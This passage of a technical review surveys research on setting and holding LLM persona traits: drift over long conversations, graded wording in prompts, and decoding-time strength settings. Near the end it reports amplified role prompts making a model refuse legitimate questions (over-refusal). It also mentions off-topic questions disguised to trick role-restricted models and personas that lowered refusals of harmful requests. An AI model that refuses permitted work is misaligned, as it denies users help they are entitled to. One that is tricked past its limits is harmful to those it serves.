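Stability is much worse within a conversation, where each reply becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers use the term "persona drift" for the gradual loss of an assigned character. In 2024, Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds of LLaMA-2-70B talking to itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026).

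Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had the same seven models talk to a neutral partner for 18 turns. The judges' average rating fell from 17.5 at turn 6 to 14.0 at turn 18 for the high persona, and from 13.2 to 10.8 for the moderate persona. The high persona's rating fell 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 but only 1.6 for Claude. The models' scores on a questionnaire about themselves hardly changed. The judges rated all the text so far at each point, and the researchers acknowledge that the increasing length may have affected the ratings. They add that the conversation may have moved away from topics that would reveal the symptoms.

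In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) removed the first of these problems by having the judges read only the latest four messages. They used GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B, and a scale from 0 to 54. In 200 conversations of 28 messages, half of them from the persona, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 under one unchanged system prompt and was still falling at the end. A developer who had tuned that prompt on the opening messages would have lost more than two thirds of the trait by then.

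*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested the longest conversations. The researchers gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the model the same test questions at each one, so that differences in the questions could not explain any change. The models became less faithful to the character over the dialogue, and the decline was larger when users asked for practical help, such as recipes and travel plans, than when they interviewed the character. No dialogue came near the model's context limit, so the models still had the prompt when their faithfulness declined.

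### What causes the drift

One proposed cause is that early text loses influence as more text follows it. In a model's attention layers, each earlier token has a share of the influence on the next one, and the shares add up to 1. A 300-token prompt makes up 30% of the first 1,000 tokens but 1% of the first 30,000, so later text may reduce its share of the influence. The shares are not exactly proportional to length, and neither Leins and colleagues nor Luz de Araujo's group measured them.

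Another explanation is that training has given models a strong habit of behaving like a helpful, articulate assistant, and that they return to it as the dialogue goes on. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested one prediction of this account by comparing each persona with the same model without a persona. Over the dialogue, the model's personality scores moved away from those of the character and towards those of the plain model. The model at first refused fewer harmful requests with a persona than without one, but its refusal rate also approached the plain model's. This is good evidence that behaviour drifts towards that of the plain model, but fading attention to the prompt could explain the same drift, since a model that ignored its prompt would also behave like the plain model.

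The content of the conversation also matters. In a more direct test, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the persona of a student with ADHD symptoms and compared free conversation with a script of repeated questions about the student's experience of lectures, group work and homework. Both conversations had nine exchanges, and the judges rated only the latest three. The persona weakened in free conversation, but the script reduced this drift by up to 97%.

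Fading attention alone does not easily explain this result or the stability of the questionnaire answers. The system prompt was just as far back in the scripted conversations, and the stable answers show that the models could still use the prompt when a question called for it. Much of what the judges recorded as drift may therefore be variation across inputs, where the models express the trait more or less depending on whether the user's message gives them occasion to. This variation is still a failure of control for a developer who wants constant warmth whatever the user brings up.

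The topic of a conversation can evidently also move a model away from its default character, even when no persona was assigned. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a direction in the activations that separates assistant-like behaviour from other characters, in models with no system prompt. The models stayed within the assistant's range during coding and writing conversations, but moved well outside it in conversations about users' emotional problems or AI self-awareness.

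Some researchers also blame sycophancy, since training does not reward acting like a distractible, disorganised student, but none of these experiments isolates its effect. Evidence from fine-tuning (further training that changes the weights) is consistent with the idea that the model tends to return to a default. In simulated civic meetings, *Point of Order* (2025) measured how accurately speech could be attributed to its speaker early and late in a run. The average change was 0.128 for personas set only by a prompt and 0.080 for fine-tuned ones, but fine-tuning reduced the change in only 12 of 18 comparisons.

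If distance from the prompt is part of the problem, repeating the prompt should help. Leins and colleagues tried this in another 1,000 conversations. The table shows three of their five methods. The rate of decline is measured from the second rating onward because no intervention could take effect before then.

| Intervention | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
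| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder to follow the persona | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full persona prompt repeated | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| New instruction about the behaviours that had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Repeating the prompt clearly affected the ratings. They rose by 0.8 points on average over the stretches that followed a repeated prompt and fell by 5.2 over the others, though the second figure includes the steep drop at the start. Each repetition applied to only one reply and then disappeared from the conversation, while every rating covered two replies, so the experiment probably understates the effect a permanent reminder could have. Sending reminders only when the ratings had dropped, instead of on a fixed schedule, made no consistent difference.

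The most effective method varied the prompt instead of keeping it fixed. A separate model compared the latest ratings with the first ones, symptom by symptom, and wrote a few sentences telling the persona what to show more or less of. This method combined feedback, specific advice and fresh wording, and the experiment doesn't show which of these made it effective. The target was whatever intensity the conversation had started with, so the result shows that changing the prompt can help hold a level, but not that anyone could have chosen that level in advance.

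## Experiments with degree words and numbers in the prompt

Experiments with graded prompts are the best evidence that prompts can set how strongly a trait is expressed. In one experiment, carefully chosen phrases set the intensity of most traits more accurately than an internal steering method did.

### Phrases for ten levels

In a 2024 study of smooth control, Zhou and colleagues tested anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness, each at ten levels. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write 1,500 questions, 300 per trait, that a model could answer at any level. One anger question was about why the listener keeps interrupting. They prompted for three-sentence answers in a tone or style described by a phrase such as "mildly annoyed" or "seething with rage". They scored the answers with Elo ratings, except for conciseness, which they measured by counting words.

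Because the phrases might not produce evenly spaced results, the researchers started with 20 candidates per trait, tried them on a separate set of questions, and kept the sequence with the best mix of low error, low spread and relevant answers. They repeated this for every model, calibrating the prompts much as one would calibrate a strength setting.

The other method was representation engineering, which here means adding a steering vector for the trait. The researchers selected its strengths by the same procedure. The table compares the two methods on Llama 2 13B. For GPT-4, it includes only prompt results because outsiders can't access the model's activations. Each cell gives the targeting error, then the spread, which is the standard deviation of scores across questions at one level.

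| Trait | GPT-4, prompts | Llama 2 13B, prompts | Llama 2 13B, steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.51 / 1.03 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 1.32 / 1.13 |
| Happiness | 0.45 / 1.33 | 0.32 / 0.82 | 1.68 / 1.92 |
| Formality | 0.73 / 1.07 | 1.24 / 0.90 | 1.90 / 1.59 |
| Understandability | 0.69 / 1.06 | 1.63 / 1.47 | 0.58 / 2.07 |
| Conciseness | 0.79 / 3.41 | 1.30 / 2.68 | 1.39 / 0.90 |

The paper does not state the unit, but judging by their size, the figures are probably steps on the ten-level scale. If so, GPT-4's errors would be about 5 to 9 points on a 100-point scale, which is good enough for many purposes. Individual answers are less dependable, because the spread is larger than the error for every trait tested on GPT-4.

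Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B were tested with both prompts and steering. Across the five traits, prompts had the lower error in 12 of the 15 comparisons and the lower spread in 11. Steering was far more consistent for conciseness, with a spread below 1 on all three models, compared with 2.7 to 3.6 for prompts. It also had a much lower error for understandability on Llama 2 13B, but only 72% of its answers were relevant to the question, compared with 91% for prompts. On Mistral 7B, steering had a lower error for understandability and also gave more relevant answers than prompts did.

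The paper's conclusion that prompting is about as good as representation engineering, or somewhat better, is fair for these models. It is some evidence against the claim that prompts cannot set intermediate intensities. However, the comparison gave each method only 20 candidates to choose from, so it made little use of the fact that a strength setting is continuous. The steering method also dates from 2023, and the models are old.

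Zhou and colleagues also report that GPT-4 did best on every trait, but in their figures Llama 2 13B had a lower error for happiness and Llama 2 70B had a slightly lower one for conciseness. Size had no clear effect within the Llama family. The 70-billion-parameter model had a higher error than the 7-billion-parameter model for anger, happiness and formality, and a lower error for the other two traits.

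### How much depends on the choice of phrase

Using the same degree words for everything would let developers skip the search. The researchers tried this with ten common expressions, including "extremely", "somewhat" and "a little bit". GPT-4's error rose from 0.51 to 1.00 for anger, from 0.45 to 1.76 for happiness, and from 0.79 to 7.17 for conciseness. A better universal list may exist, because half of the expressions were negations such as "not extremely", and "not extremely angry" can still mean quite angry in ordinary English.

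Phrases that worked well on other models were a poor substitute too. When the researchers chose GPT-4's phrases by their performance on the other models, its error for understandability rose from 0.69 to 2.30. Most other errors also rose, though a few stayed the same or fell slightly. The best phrases sometimes differed greatly between models. To reach level 3 for formality, the search picked "highly inappropriate" for GPT-4 and "neutral" for Llama 2 70B. The order of the phrases also varied in some cases. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues similarly found that the single word "moderate" produced nearly twice as many symptoms in GPT 5.1's accounts as in Claude's.

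A prompt can set a trait's strength accurately, but only after a developer measures what each phrase does in that particular model. The developer has to measure again after switching models, just as with a strength setting.

### Graded personality

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues tested nine levels of each of the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). Their prompts drew on 104 adjectives that mark the low or high end of a trait, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, and qualified them with words such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely". They combined the 45 trait levels with 50 short biographies to simulate 2,250 people for each model, each of whom answered a 300-item personality questionnaire.

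In 11 of the 12 models, the average rank correlation between requested level and questionnaire score was at least 0.80. Scores for traits the prompt didn't target mostly changed little. In one 62-billion-parameter version of Google's Flan-PaLM, for instance, the median openness score stayed near the midpoint of 3 when the prompt set a different trait. Among untargeted traits, conscientiousness and neuroticism changed the most.

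The researchers also measured the gap between the lowest and highest levels, which can be at most 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Flan-PaLM 540B averaged a gap of 3.67, but the three smallest models reached about 2 at most, and Mistral 7B Instruct reached only 0.78. Only one of the twelve models had a rank correlation below 0.80, so at least two of the three smallest put the levels largely in the right order while using about half of the scale or less.

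Questionnaire scores are weak evidence about the text a model writes, so the study's test of written posts matters more. Four of the larger models wrote social media posts as the same simulated people, and a research tool that infers personality from text scored the posts. The rank correlation between these scores and the requested levels, averaged over the five traits, ranged from 0.68 for Flan-PaLM 540B to 0.82 for GPT-4o. For single traits, it ranged from 0.47 for openness in Flan-PaLM to 0.89 for agreeableness in GPT-4o. These correlations cover 450 simulated people at once, so differences between the biographies lower them. Values around 0.8 are therefore more impressive than they would be for averaged scores.

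Questionnaire scores and scores for the posts correlated at 0.67 on average. Contreras found almost no link between what models report about themselves and how people rate their behaviour, but he compared different models with one another. Here, a prompt about being talkative pushes the same model's questionnaire answers and posts in the same direction, so the two are bound to agree better.

*SAC* (Specific Attribute Control; Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) divides personality more finely, into 16 factors, including warmth, distrust and orderliness. Its prompt names a trait and a level from 1 to 5, and lists adjectives to anchor each level. The warmth scale runs from "mildly warm, occasionally empathetic, reservedly caring" at level 1 to "extremely warm, deeply empathetic, overwhelmingly supportive" at level 5, so it has no level for coldness.

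The questions cover five aspects of the trait, which the researchers call intensity factors: how often the model does something, how deeply it engages, how easily the behaviour is triggered, how much effort it makes and how willing it is. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 11,520 such questions. In all three, level 1 lowered the trait score from its starting value, level 3 left it nearly unchanged and level 5 raised it. The researchers did not test levels 2 and 4, and their charts give no error figures.

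The paper contrasts this with on/off prompts, which describe a person who is high in the trait without naming a level. These prompts moved the score the wrong way for 11 of the 16 traits in Claude, 10 in Gemini and 3 in GPT-4o. A description of a warm person lowered Claude's warmth score from 4.9 to 2.3. This is hard to believe, because on/off prompts moved models in the expected direction in most of the experiments with fixed instructions. A fault in the set-up seems at least as likely as a real effect of the prompts. The comparison is also uneven, because the on/off tests used a different questionnaire.

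The main problem with SAC as evidence is that a model could get a perfect result by copying the number in its prompt. The prompt tells the model to operate at level 5 and then asks it to rate itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Chittem and colleagues collected no free text that would show whether the model also writes more warmly at level 5 than at level 3.

### Numbered levels for six traits

The January 2026 study by Labroo and colleagues, the most detailed of the four, tested how numbers in the prompt affect humour, persuasiveness, clarity, politeness, assertiveness and formality in generated text. The prompt gave the desired level as a fraction, such as 1/4, and explained only that 0/4 means no presence of the trait and 4/4 means maximal presence. The model had to infer what intermediate levels such as 2/4 mean, and the levels were not calibrated beforehand.

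Each of the three tasks had 75 items. In the first, the model argued for a claim, for example that social media sites should not have to verify users' identities. In the second, it continued a short story, and in the third, it wrote a description from a few pieces of structured data. The main models were Llama 3.2 11B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-14B. For each item, the researchers correlated the judge's ranking of the five texts with the requested order, then averaged the correlations over the 75 items in each task.

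With one trait in the prompt, Gemma scored at least 0.93 and Qwen at least 0.87 in every task for every trait except clarity. Llama ranged from 0.66 to 0.93. Gemma's average for formality in stories rounded to 1.00. These results are strong given that the prompts used bare numbers and didn't describe the middle levels.

Smaller models generally did worse, but size didn't fully explain the scores. Phi, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 0.38 for humour in arguments and 0.17 in stories. Gemma 4B, which is about the same size, scored between 0.83 and 0.94 for formality, far above Phi in every task.

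Clarity is the exception among the traits. In arguments, the correlation was −0.02 for Llama, 0.52 for Gemma and 0.65 for Qwen. In descriptions of structured data, it was 0.21, 0.15 and 0.64. Gemma and Qwen controlled clarity well only in stories, at 0.92 and 0.89. One likely reason is that training has taught these models to write clearly by default, so writing unclearly goes against their training and they have little room to become clearer. The 2024 results are consistent with this, since understandability had the largest error of the five traits in Mistral 7B and the two smaller Llama models.

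The judge could also be part of the problem. A short argument and a fully explained one can both seem clear, and GPT-4.1 may prefer one while the writing model, when asked for clarity, produces the other. The human check on the judge included only one clarity ranking per person, or three verdicts in all, which is too few to show whether this happened.

### Asking for two traits at once

Developers rarely care about only one trait, so Labroo and colleagues paired humour with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness, which users could reasonably want to set separately. In the harder version of the test, the prompt specified each of the five levels of the first trait in turn, along with a random level of the second. The table gives the rank correlation for each trait alone and with a random level of its partner, averaged over the three tasks.

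| Trait | Llama 3.2 11B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.77 → 0.35 | 0.95 → 0.79 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.83 → 0.54 | 0.98 → 0.75 | 0.96 → 0.82 |
| Clarity | 0.21 → −0.01 | 0.53 → 0.07 | 0.73 → 0.55 |
| Politeness | 0.78 → 0.62 | 0.97 → 0.72 | 0.94 → 0.84 |
| Formality | 0.88 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 0.86 | 0.98 → 0.92 |
| Assertiveness | 0.69 → 0.42 | 0.97 → 0.82 | 0.94 → 0.86 |

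The correlation fell in 53 of the 54 combinations of trait, task and model, and rose by 0.01 in the other. The size of the fall varied a lot. For humour in arguments, Gemma's correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.83, which leaves the levels mostly in order. For humour in structured text, Llama's correlation was 0.17, which is close to random. The fall was statistically significant in 47 of the 54 combinations, and four of the seven exceptions were Qwen's.

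The judge may account for some of the interference between traits, but probably not all of it. If GPT-4.1 rates persuasive texts as less funny whatever jokes they contain, random levels of persuasiveness would distort the humour ranking even if the writing model had followed the prompt correctly. Another version of the experiment reduces this problem by holding the second trait at one level while the first goes from 0 to 4, so that the judge compares texts that should all be equally persuasive. Correlations still fell in most cases, though usually by less. For persuasiveness in structured text, Gemma's correlation was 0.99 when persuasiveness was the only trait requested, 0.91 with humour held at one level and 0.79 with humour at random levels.

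Some of it may come from requests that conflict. When Gemma described structured data, the correlation for politeness was 0.42 with clarity set to 0 and 0.94 with clarity set to 4. It is hard to be recognisably polite in a sentence that nobody can follow, and a human writer might have the same difficulty. The correlation for assertiveness similarly rose from 0.28 with formality set to 0 to 0.86 with formality set to 4.

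A clearer failure involved an item of data linking a man named Sundiata Gaines to a team in Georgia. When the prompt asked only for humour at 4 out of 4, Llama wrote that his team spirit was as strong as the peach cobbler at the local diner. It wrote the identical sentence when the prompt asked for humour at 0 and persuasiveness at 3 out of 4. Yet when the prompt asked only for humour at 0, Llama just reported that Gaines was a member of the team. With two traits in the prompt, the model may have attached the numbers to the wrong ones, or treated the mention of humour as a request for it.

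Serapio-García and colleagues also found interference, using a different measure. They set all five personality traits at once, each to its lowest or highest level. When the prompt set agreeableness alone, Flan-PaLM 8B's median questionnaire score for that trait ran from 2.37 to 4.12, a gap of 1.75 points. When the prompt set all five traits, the gap shrank to 0.64 points, from 2.88 to 3.52. The largest models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, did better, with traits still moving by at least 2.5 points on average.

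Traits requested together may therefore interfere less with each other in larger models, but no model in the study by Labroo and colleagues has more than 14 billion parameters, and the questionnaire test used only extreme trait levels. None of these four studies tested whether a leading model can combine intermediate levels of two traits, such as slight humour and moderate persuasiveness.

Asking a model to change one trait can also change another. In the SAC experiments, as warmth increased, distrust and reserve decreased. Chittem and colleagues take this as a sign that models have learned a coherent picture of human personality. That may be right, although the prompt includes a warning that changing one trait may affect others. The link is an unwanted side effect for a developer who wants an assistant that is both warm and reserved.

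### What correct order can conceal

Three of the four studies support graded prompts mainly with evidence about order. Rank correlation ignores the size of the steps, and it can stay surprisingly high when a model repeats the same text at different levels. The next table shows the score five texts would get if some levels shared the same text, the rest were in order, and the judge rated identical texts as tied.

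| Texts for levels 0 to 4 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Five different texts | 1.00 |
| Levels 2 and 3 share a text | 0.97 |
| Levels 0 and 1 share a text, and so do 3 and 4 | 0.95 |
| Levels 0 and 1 share a text, and 2 to 4 share another | 0.87 |
| Level 0 has its own text, and 1 to 4 share another | 0.71 |

A model that treated the numbers as an on/off switch could thus score as high as 0.87. Llama's scores for humour alone, from 0.73 to 0.81, are all below that, so they could come from such a switch or from five distinct levels that sometimes come out in the wrong order. Gemma's 0.98 for formality in arguments is better evidence of several levels. A model that produced only three distinct levels could score at most 0.95, so in most cases the judge must have told at least four levels apart.

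The texts Labroo and colleagues publish include clear cases of bunching. In one of Llama's arguments about online privacy, the text for humour level 0 is a sober paragraph. Level 1 already compares internet users to people wearing neon signs and technology companies to nightclub bouncers, and level 2 opens with the same neon-sign joke, almost word for word. Nearly all of the change happens between "none" and "a little", where a user who wanted only a little humour would need the finest control. When Llama continued a story at five levels of persuasiveness, the texts for levels 2 and 3 were identical.

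A handful of examples cannot show how common this is. Finding out would require scoring each text on an absolute scale and measuring the size of the steps, as Zhou and colleagues did. Of the four studies, only theirs reports targeting error, and they got low errors after searching for the right phrases in each model. For capable models and single traits such as formality or politeness, plain numbers in a prompt are enough to produce texts that rank in the right order, from less of the trait to more. The evidence is much weaker for clarity, for small models and for two traits at once. None of these experiments tested whether an uncalibrated request for 2 out of 4 produces text that is about half as formal or funny as the model can make it.

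## Experiments that add a strength setting during decoding

With graded prompts, a developer has to change the wording to change a trait's intensity. Another approach keeps the prompt fixed and adds a numerical strength setting outside it. Software can measure how far an instruction such as "Be warm" shifts a model's logits, then multiply that shift by the chosen number. This happens during decoding, the stage at which logits become text, one token at a time.

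### How the method works

For each new token, the software runs the model twice on the same conversation, once with a default system prompt and once with a system prompt that contains the trait instruction. It subtracts the default logits from the prompted ones, multiplies the difference by a strength λ and adds the result to the default logits:

z = z_default + λ(z_prompt − z_default).

The software turns z into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to both copies of the conversation and repeats the process for the next token. If λ is 0, the model behaves as it would without the instruction. If λ is 1, the result is ordinary prompting. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the instruction's effect, values above 1 exaggerate it, and negative values push the text away from the trait.

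In a made-up example, the model has only two candidates for the next token, one warm and one neutral. The log-odds of the warm token are −2 by default and +1 with the instruction. The difference is 3, so the log-odds at strength λ are −2 + 3λ.

| λ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the warm token | −2 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Probability of the warm token | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

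Ordinary prompting makes the warm token 73% likely. A developer who wants 50% can set λ to two thirds instead of looking for a new phrase. λ is continuous, but its effect is not linear. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds 35 percentage points, while raising it from 1.5 to 2 adds only 6. The effect follows the same S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to examples in a prompt, so λ needs calibration too.

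Whole answers are harder to predict than single tokens because each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a warm opening can make later words warmer even under the default prompt. The result also depends on the rule for picking tokens. Dong and colleagues, who call their version of the method "system prompt strength", always took the most likely token. Under that rule, the invented model would write the neutral token when λ is below two thirds and the warm one when it is above. The average warmth over many texts can still rise gradually, because different words switch at different strengths.

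Strengths above 1 also risk producing words that don't suit the sentence, because the formula boosts each token according to the factor by which the instruction changes its probability. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of "great" from 0.2 to 0.6, and that of "wowza" from 0.0001 to 0.004. With ordinary prompting (λ = 1), "great" is 150 times as likely as "wowza". The instruction tripled the probability of "great" and multiplied that of "wowza" by 40, and each extra unit of λ applies those factors again. At λ = 2, "great" is only about 11 times as likely, and at λ = 3, "wowza" is more likely than "great".

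### Earlier versions of the idea

The formula comes from image generators, where it is called "classifier-free guidance" and makes pictures follow their text prompts more closely. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*. In most of their tests, they compared a model's predictions with and without its prompt. For a chatbot, they instead compared predictions under the default system prompt with those under an edited one, such as one asking for a sad response. Dong's group later made the same kind of comparison.

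The experiment used 1,740 combinations of 25 system prompts and 46 user messages. The chatbot answered each combination with ordinary prompting and with the strength setting λ between 1 and 6. In a blind comparison, 71 people cast 611 votes. At λ = 3, they judged that the amplified answer followed the system prompt better 75% of the time and was no less relevant to the user's message. Relevance declined from λ = 4 onwards. Voters only chose which answer followed the system prompt better, so the result concerns steerability and doesn't show whether a user could get a moderately sad answer, for example.

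*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) used the same subtraction to control how much a model adapts its answer to a statement about the user, such as "I am a toddler". Its scale puts ordinary prompting at 0 instead of 1, so adding 1 to its settings converts them to λ. Fifteen people each rated how well 70 film descriptions written by Llama 2 7B were tailored to a stated taste in films. The ratings rose as λ went from 0 to 4, with a rank correlation of 0.67. This is useful evidence because people did the rating, but a rank correlation measures only order, not how much the ratings rose.

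Negative settings can introduce factual errors as well as remove a trait. One sample prompt gave the user's grade in elementary school science, a D−, and asked for Newton's second law. At λ = −2, the model wrongly called it the "law of torque" and described rotation. A developer would probably expect that setting to produce a drier or more advanced explanation.

The method of combining two sets of predictions also affects how gradually trait scores change. *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) paired prompts for the Big Five personality traits with control prompts on unrelated topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Contrastive decoding, which amplifies the difference between predictions, raised trait scores gradually, while mixture decoding tended to jump between extremes. The useful settings ranged from −10 to 0 for contrastive decoding and from 0 to 1 for mixture decoding. The scores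 came from a personality questionnaire, not from generated text.

### Amplifying the whole system prompt

In their January 2026 paper, Dong and colleagues write the formula as

z = z_prompt + α(z_prompt − z_default).

Since z_prompt is z_default plus the difference between the two, this equals z_default + (1 + α)(z_prompt − z_default). Their α is λ − 1 if both use the same default prompt. They tested α at 0, 1 and 2 (λ at 1, 2 and 3) on five open-weight models and five benchmarks.

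One benchmark was the mathematics test on which Qwen 2.5 14B scored almost as well when playing a weak student as when playing a strong one. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers for the weak student, then for the strong one.

| Model | λ = 1 (prompt alone) | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.0 / 91.0 | 46.5 / 89.5 | 30.0 / 83.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.0 / 92.5 | 31.5 / 90.0 | 11.0 / 75.5 |
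| Qwen 2.5 32B | 94.5 / 95.0 | 44.5 / 96.5 | 21.5 / 83.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 / 83.5 | 12.5 / 75.5 | 12.5 / 65.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 19.0 / 89.0 | 13.0 / 88.0 | 10.5 / 81.5 |

At λ = 2, Qwen 2.5 14B got most problems wrong when playing the weak student but lost only 2.5 points when playing the strong student, so it was mostly acting on the role. At λ = 3, its strong-student score fell to 75.5%, so some of the further weak-student errors may come from general damage to the model. The highest setting did not improve Llama's results, since its weak-student score stayed at 12.5% and its strong-student score fell another 10 points.

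This is a large gain in steerability from a prompt that had almost no effect at its normal strength. There is less evidence on controllability. The score of Qwen 2.5 14B's weak student fell 60 points between λ = 1 and λ = 2, and the published results for this test don't include any values of λ in between. A teacher who wanted a simulated student with a score of 60% might find one between those settings, or might find that the score drops suddenly.

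The readability test comes closer to measuring controllability because it has numerical targets. The researchers told the models to write as people aged 6, 12, 18 and 25, assigned each persona a target school grade and measured the text's grade level with the Flesch–Kincaid formula. The results below are for Qwen 2.5 14B with the shorter version of each prompt.

| Persona | Target grade | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
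|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-year-old | 2 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| 12-year-old | 7 | 12.9 | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| 18-year-old | 12 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| 25-year-old | 16 | 16.1 | 15.5 | 15.2 |

At λ = 3, the 12-year-old and 18-year-old personas were almost exactly on target. Text from the 6-year-old persona was still more than four grades too high, and the 25-year-old persona had been closest to its target without amplification. The prompt's wording also affected the grade level, as a more detailed prompt for the 18-year-old produced text at grade 9.1 at the same strength. The targeting error, averaged over both versions of the prompts, fell from 3.4 grades to 1.8. The other four models also improved at λ = 3, but only by 0.3 to 0.7 grades.

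This test combined graded prompts with one shared strength, λ. The ages in the prompts set the level, and λ increased their effect on the output. Choosing a separate λ for each age would have reduced the error further, but no tested value brought the output for the 6-year-old prompt near grade 2.

### Side effects and the choice of baseline

Another benchmark assigns a model a narrow role, such as medical assistant, and checks whether it answers questions within that field and refuses others. As the strength increased, acceptance of legitimate questions fell in all five models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 98.9% to 72.5% at λ = 2 and 43.9% at λ = 3. These results, from the paper's main table, contradict Dong and colleagues' statement in the text that acceptance stays stable or even rises. The model refused more off-topic questions largely because it refused more questions of every kind,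 an over-refusal that Dong and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper.

They reduced it by changing the baseline from the default prompt to one for an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of its role, and subtracting the logits under that prompt instead. The table shows the percentage of each kind of question that Llama handled correctly with each baseline. "Disguised" questions are off-topic ones worded to trick the model into answering.

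| Method | Answers legitimate questions | Refuses off-topic questions | Refuses disguised questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 98.9 | 17.9 | 1.4 |
| λ = 3, default baseline | 43.9 | 80.7 | 30.4 |
| λ = 3, "overly helpful" baseline | 97.1 | 55.3 | 3.5 |

The new baseline kept nearly all the legitimate answers while tripling refusals of off-topic questions. It did much worse against disguised off-topic questions, in Llama and the other four models, although the paper presents these questions as a case where it works particularly well.

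The baseline matters because the method amplifies every difference between the two prompts, including those the developer did not intend. In an example from He et al., telling a model that the user is weak in science also tells it that the subject is science, so amplifying that statement makes the model talk more about science. If the baseline says that the user is strong in science, the subject cancels out and the difference in ability remains. For warmth, a developer might contrast "Be warm" with "Be cold", but λ = 0 would then produce a cold answer instead of a neutral one.

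Amplification made one model less sensitive to wording. Dong and colleagues tried five phrasings of the system prompt on Qwen 2.5 7B, using a benchmark of checkable instructions, such as writing at least 300 words without commas. Accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% with ordinary prompting and from 65.0% to 68.6% at λ = 2, where the phrasing that had been worst became the best. A strength setting may therefore reduce developers' need to search for phrases, a search that Zhou and colleagues had to repeat for every model.

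### A separate slider for each trait

A single λ strengthens everything in a system prompt at once. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each trait its own setting. Its system, Malleable Prompting, lets a user turn a phrase such as "funny" into a slider. For each slider, the software takes the difference between the model's next-token log-probabilities with and without the phrase and multiplies it by the slider's value. It then adds the results for all the sliders to the baseline. Log-probabilities work as well as logits here because the two differ only by a constant, which cancels out in the final probabilities.

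Adding the effects assumes that traits do not interact. The software measures "funny" and "formal" separately, so the sum may miss the dry wit that a model might produce when the two are combined.

The researchers tested the method on 100 writing requests from real chatbot conversations and 30 combinations of one to three traits, requesting each trait at seven levels. They compared the sliders with a numeric prompt such as "formality: 2/7", using Qwen3-8B for both. GPT-5-mini rated the intensity of each trait from 1 to 7. The best-fit line through the ratings had an average slope of 0.61 with the sliders and 0.32 with the prompts. This means that from level 1 to level 7, the ratings rose by about 3.7 points with the sliders and 1.9 with the prompts, compared with an ideal of 6. A second judge, GPT-5.4, produced similar figures.

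This is good evidence that the sliders shifted the model's output further than numbers in the prompt did. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the sliders are better calibrated, since their slopes are closer to 1, but the design gives less support for that because the seven levels meant different things in the two methods. In the prompts, 4/7 meant a moderate amount of the trait. For the sliders, the levels were evenly spaced values of λ from −10 to 10, so level 4 was λ = 0, where the trait phrase has no effect, and levels 1 to 3 pushed the text away from the trait. Going from strong suppression to strong amplification would probably produce a steeper slope than prompting for different amounts of the trait, regardless of how accurately either method hit the levels in between.

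The slope also can't show whether intermediate levels exist, because a trait that jumps from low to high can produce a similar slope. The real curves may well have been flat at the upper end, because the effect stopped growing at about λ = 3.33, the lowest positive strength tested.

The researchers then gave the finished slider a range from 0 to 3. The evaluation had tested 0 and 3.33 but nothing in between, so 0 was the only slider setting it measured. Their sample texts suggest gradual change within the range. An announcement of a campus event is plain at λ = 0 and gains an exclamation mark at 1. At 2 it tells readers to get ready to make a difference, and at 3 it also invites them to celebrate and show their love for a greener future. Nobody has shown that other traits and requests change as smoothly. The user study, in which 12 people tried to match target texts, did not measure the curve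 either.

The ratings have two further problems. Three of the researchers rated 126 of the texts themselves, and their agreement with the judge was moderate, at 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge may often have confused neighbouring levels. The paper also reports no separate score for coherence, even though the strengths went up to 10.

### Several traits, and traits a model already has

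The sliders coped better than prompts with a second trait. The table gives the average slopes from GPT-5.4's ratings.

| Traits requested | Numeric prompts | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Two | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Three | 0.26 | 0.43 |

Adding a second trait weakened control by prompt, as in the experiments by Labroo and colleagues. The slope for prompts fell by about a third, while the slope for sliders hardly changed until there were three traits. Each row uses different combinations of traits, so some of the decline could come from which traits were chosen rather than how many.

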